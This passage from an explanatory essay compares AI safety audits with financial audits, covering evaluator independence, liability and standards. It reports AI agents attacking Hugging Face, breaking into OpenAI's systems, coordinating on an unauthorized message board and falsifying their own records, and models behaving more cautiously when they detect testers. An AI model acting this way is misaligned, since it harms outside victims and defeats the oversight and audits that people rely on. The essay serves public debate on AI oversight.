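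The names of the levels can mislead anyone used to financial audits. A clean opinion on a company's accounts covers fraud as well as error, but an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone, so a developer as dishonest as McKesson & Robbins might well pass. The paper that defines the levels acknowledges that some other fields would not count an AAL-1 review as an audit.

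Cost is unlikely to be what stops large developers. For a company just above Illinois's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million audit would take

1 ÷ 500 = 0.2%

of a year's revenue. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, since a deeper audit means showing outsiders valuable trade secrets. The proposal borrows solutions from company mergers, such as letting a small team read documents on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

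Several of the people who wrote this proposal work for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups that could expect to do these audits or help with them. Colonel Carter was in the same position when he testified to the Senate in 1933. The strongest check on the proposal would come from people who are unlikely to sell audits or have to buy them.

### The industry's narrower view

In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described a much more modest role for outsiders. Outsiders can confirm a developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods. They can test the model with their own methods, including attempts to get around its safeguards. They can also supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example in a classified field.

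The forum's report expressly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance. Developers would decide when to bring in outsiders and how much to show them, and the outsiders would complement internal safety work without replacing it. Under the Brundage proposal, an auditor would instead look at the whole company, and at higher levels could examine things the developer had not offered.

The forum's report is narrower partly because it mainly describes what members already do or are considering, while Brundage and colleagues describe what they hope will exist one day. It also sensibly recommends matching effort to risk. Checking a few results may be enough for a weak model, while a model close to a dangerous threshold may also need independent tests.

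The forum's third role does not fit auditing well. An assessor who designs a developer's biology tests helps prepare the safety report. If the assessor later vouches for that report, they are checking their own work, as Andersen was when it audited partnerships it had advised Enron on. The developer may still benefit from the help, but it is not independent assurance.

### Reviews that outsiders have already done

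The review that most resembles a financial audit covered a report Anthropic wrote on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined the report's methods and evidence. It also saw an unredacted version of a safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

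For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The report appeared two months before the attack on Hugging Face, so developers had allowed at least one broad review before a scandal forced them to.

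After the attack, OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail:

- **Scope:** The work mostly covered July 7 to 13. It excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's plans to fix the problems.
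- **Access:** The researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices over three visits. They received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.
- **Payment:** METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.
- **Publication:** METR could describe the general terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other information that was not public.

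The findings were unflattering to OpenAI. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is a good partial answer to the problem of redactions, because someone who has seen the missing text tells readers whether it matters.

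The time limit was a more serious weakness. Three people reading 1,300 records in six days would each have to get through

1,300 ÷ (3 × 6) ≈ 72

a day, and METR described every record as extremely long. The researchers therefore left much of the reading to AI systems, which METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. His colleague Ajeya Cotra said the team understood the complex way the agents had organized themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

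Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said the review had arguably missed the most important events. He thought the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure was probably better evidence of how serious the incident was. OpenAI's own report covered the longer period, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes, but METR did not see OpenAI's report in advance or check its claims. OpenAI called the collaboration an important precedent. Both have a point, since OpenAI gave outsiders far more access than it had to but also chose what they could examine.

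METR found that about 7% of the agent records it evaluated contained entries the agents themselves had falsified, though only on a small scale. Unlike any auditor of company accounts so far, an AI auditor therefore has to consider that the system under examination may have altered the records, even if everyone at the company is honest.

### Few evaluators and very few clients

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on independent safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the British government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. The United States had about 15,000 CPAs in 1933. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the accountants had thousands of companies to serve and AI evaluators have perhaps a dozen.

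Finding the right mix of skills may be harder than finding enough people. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* also reports Chiodo's warning that, without access to the staff who can explain them, a million documents are no more useful to an auditor than none.

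The small number of developers also makes independence difficult. In other fields, an auditor is often considered too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator with five clients paying equal fees would get 20% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to meet a 15% limit and ten to meet a 10% limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that evaluators could take on other work.

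Evaluators can also depend on a developer for access, even if it pays them nothing. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". To its credit, METR disclosed a similar pressure in its August report. It said it had been aware that its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions, but readers cannot tell what a less cautious draft would have contained.

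A common proposal is to have companies and governments pay into a shared fund that hires the evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists supports this, and so does Anthropic. Central payment was one of the reforms that together made Gujarat's pollution auditors more honest. With a fund, evaluators would no longer fear losing a fee, but they would still fear losing access. METR took no fee from OpenAI and still worried about the relationship, so a legal right of access may do more for evaluators' independence than changing how they are paid.

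In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter proposing another partial remedy. They urged developers to admit several evaluation groups, give them the same access as the company's own safety staff, and leave them full control over what they write. A developer would find it harder to punish one critical group if others were likely to report the same thing.

Embedding evaluators in a company, as Anthropic has promised to do, would give them access to people as well as documents. Chiodo worries that they would befriend the staff and find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Financial auditors also spend months in their clients' offices, which is one reason American law makes the lead partner leave a client's audit after five years. A shorter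 limit would probably suit embedded evaluators, who would be there all year.

### Customers, bystanders and lawsuits

A business that relies on an audit of an AI system's safeguards when deciding whether to buy it is in much the same position as a lender who relies on audited accounts. It can read the report, refuse to buy, and estimate its loss if the report was wrong. Insurers could be even more demanding readers. Some already exclude harm caused by AI from their policies because they cannot estimate the risk, and Brundage and colleagues think audits would help them price it. Insurers lose money when an auditor is too lenient, so it might also be better for them, rather than the developer, to pay the auditor.

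Other victims have no such relationship with the developer. Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers after an auditor wrongly confirmed that the model would refuse to help with such attacks. The hospital bought nothing, and may never have used the model or read its system card. Investors who sue under the 1933 Act may not have read the accounts either, but they have at least bought the security. The hospital would have to show that the developer would have held back or fixed the model if the auditor had done the job properly, and that the criminals could not have used another model instead.

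The possible damages from an AI audit are also much harder to limit. Damages under section 11 of the 1933 Act cannot exceed what investors paid in the offering, so an accountant can work out the worst case before signing. An AI auditor who charged $1 million could face claims of $1 billion from hospitals, banks and people the auditor had never heard of. Judge Cardozo feared liability of this kind in the Ultramares case.

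Brundage and colleagues expect that evaluators, which have far less money than developers or insurers, might refuse to examine the riskiest systems. An evaluator might also fear a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practices, designed so that victims still have someone to sue.

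The threat of a lawsuit is one of the main reasons for a financial auditor to be careful. Protecting AI evaluators from the developers they criticize carries little risk, because it makes honest reporting safer, but it is harder to justify shielding careless evaluators from lawsuits by victims. A cap on damages, set at some multiple of the evaluator's fee, might keep evaluators in business while still making carelessness expensive.

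### Can auditors judge safety without agreed standards?

Opponents of compulsory AI audits can fairly object that auditors would make subjective judgements, since no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Even supporters agree that such a standard is missing. Brundage and colleagues write that the field has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum says that the lack of technical standards makes assessors' results hard to compare.

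The precedent from the 1930s is only partly reassuring. Auditing standards followed the requirement to audit, but they took more than a decade, and McKesson's auditors missed a large fraud in the meantime. Accountants also started with an advantage, because they had already been auditing companies for decades and could agree on how to count cash.

This history supports starting with claims auditors can already check, such as whether a developer ran a test or followed its release procedure. Auditors could also give opinions about future risk if they explained their reasoning and did not present the result as a pass. California is working on standards without waiting for Congress. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organizations and another creating a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether the state should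 define an adequate audit.

### Models that behave differently under test

A safety test is of little use if the model behaves better for testers than for customers. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models answered the same tasks differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognized the person. Newer models don't, so testers have lost one way of noticing the problem. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve it.

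Chiodo proposes examining how the model behaves in ordinary use, when nothing suggests that an auditor is watching. The engineers in Gujarat did something similar by returning to factories without warning. Steinhardt objects that samples of ordinary use do not reveal new problems before they occur, and he is right that nobody should wait for a real attack to learn whether a model would assist one. An auditor needs evidence from both ordinary use and tests, and a large difference between the two would be worth publishing. Until testers can reliably hide that they are testing, a good test result deserves less weight than a bad one.

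### False confidence

An audit can also do harm by persuading people to trust something they would otherwise have treated with care. Siegel-Singh compares AI audits to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Another example comes from aviation, where American regulators had let Boeing's own employees certify most of the 737 MAX. Of the employees with that job, 39% said they felt undue pressure from management. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

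Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Financial audits support both views. The law ensured that nearly every listed company had an auditor, but WorldCom's auditor, Andersen, still did not press the company for its ledger.

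Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level of assurance, its scope and anything the auditor left out. Specialists would find this useful, but many customers would notice only that the model had been audited. A developer could make that less likely by printing the auditor's opinion beside each claim in the system card. In the invented card, readers would see "confirmed" next to the 31 hacking tasks and "the evidence we saw supports this, but we cannot confirm it" next to the claim about weapons.
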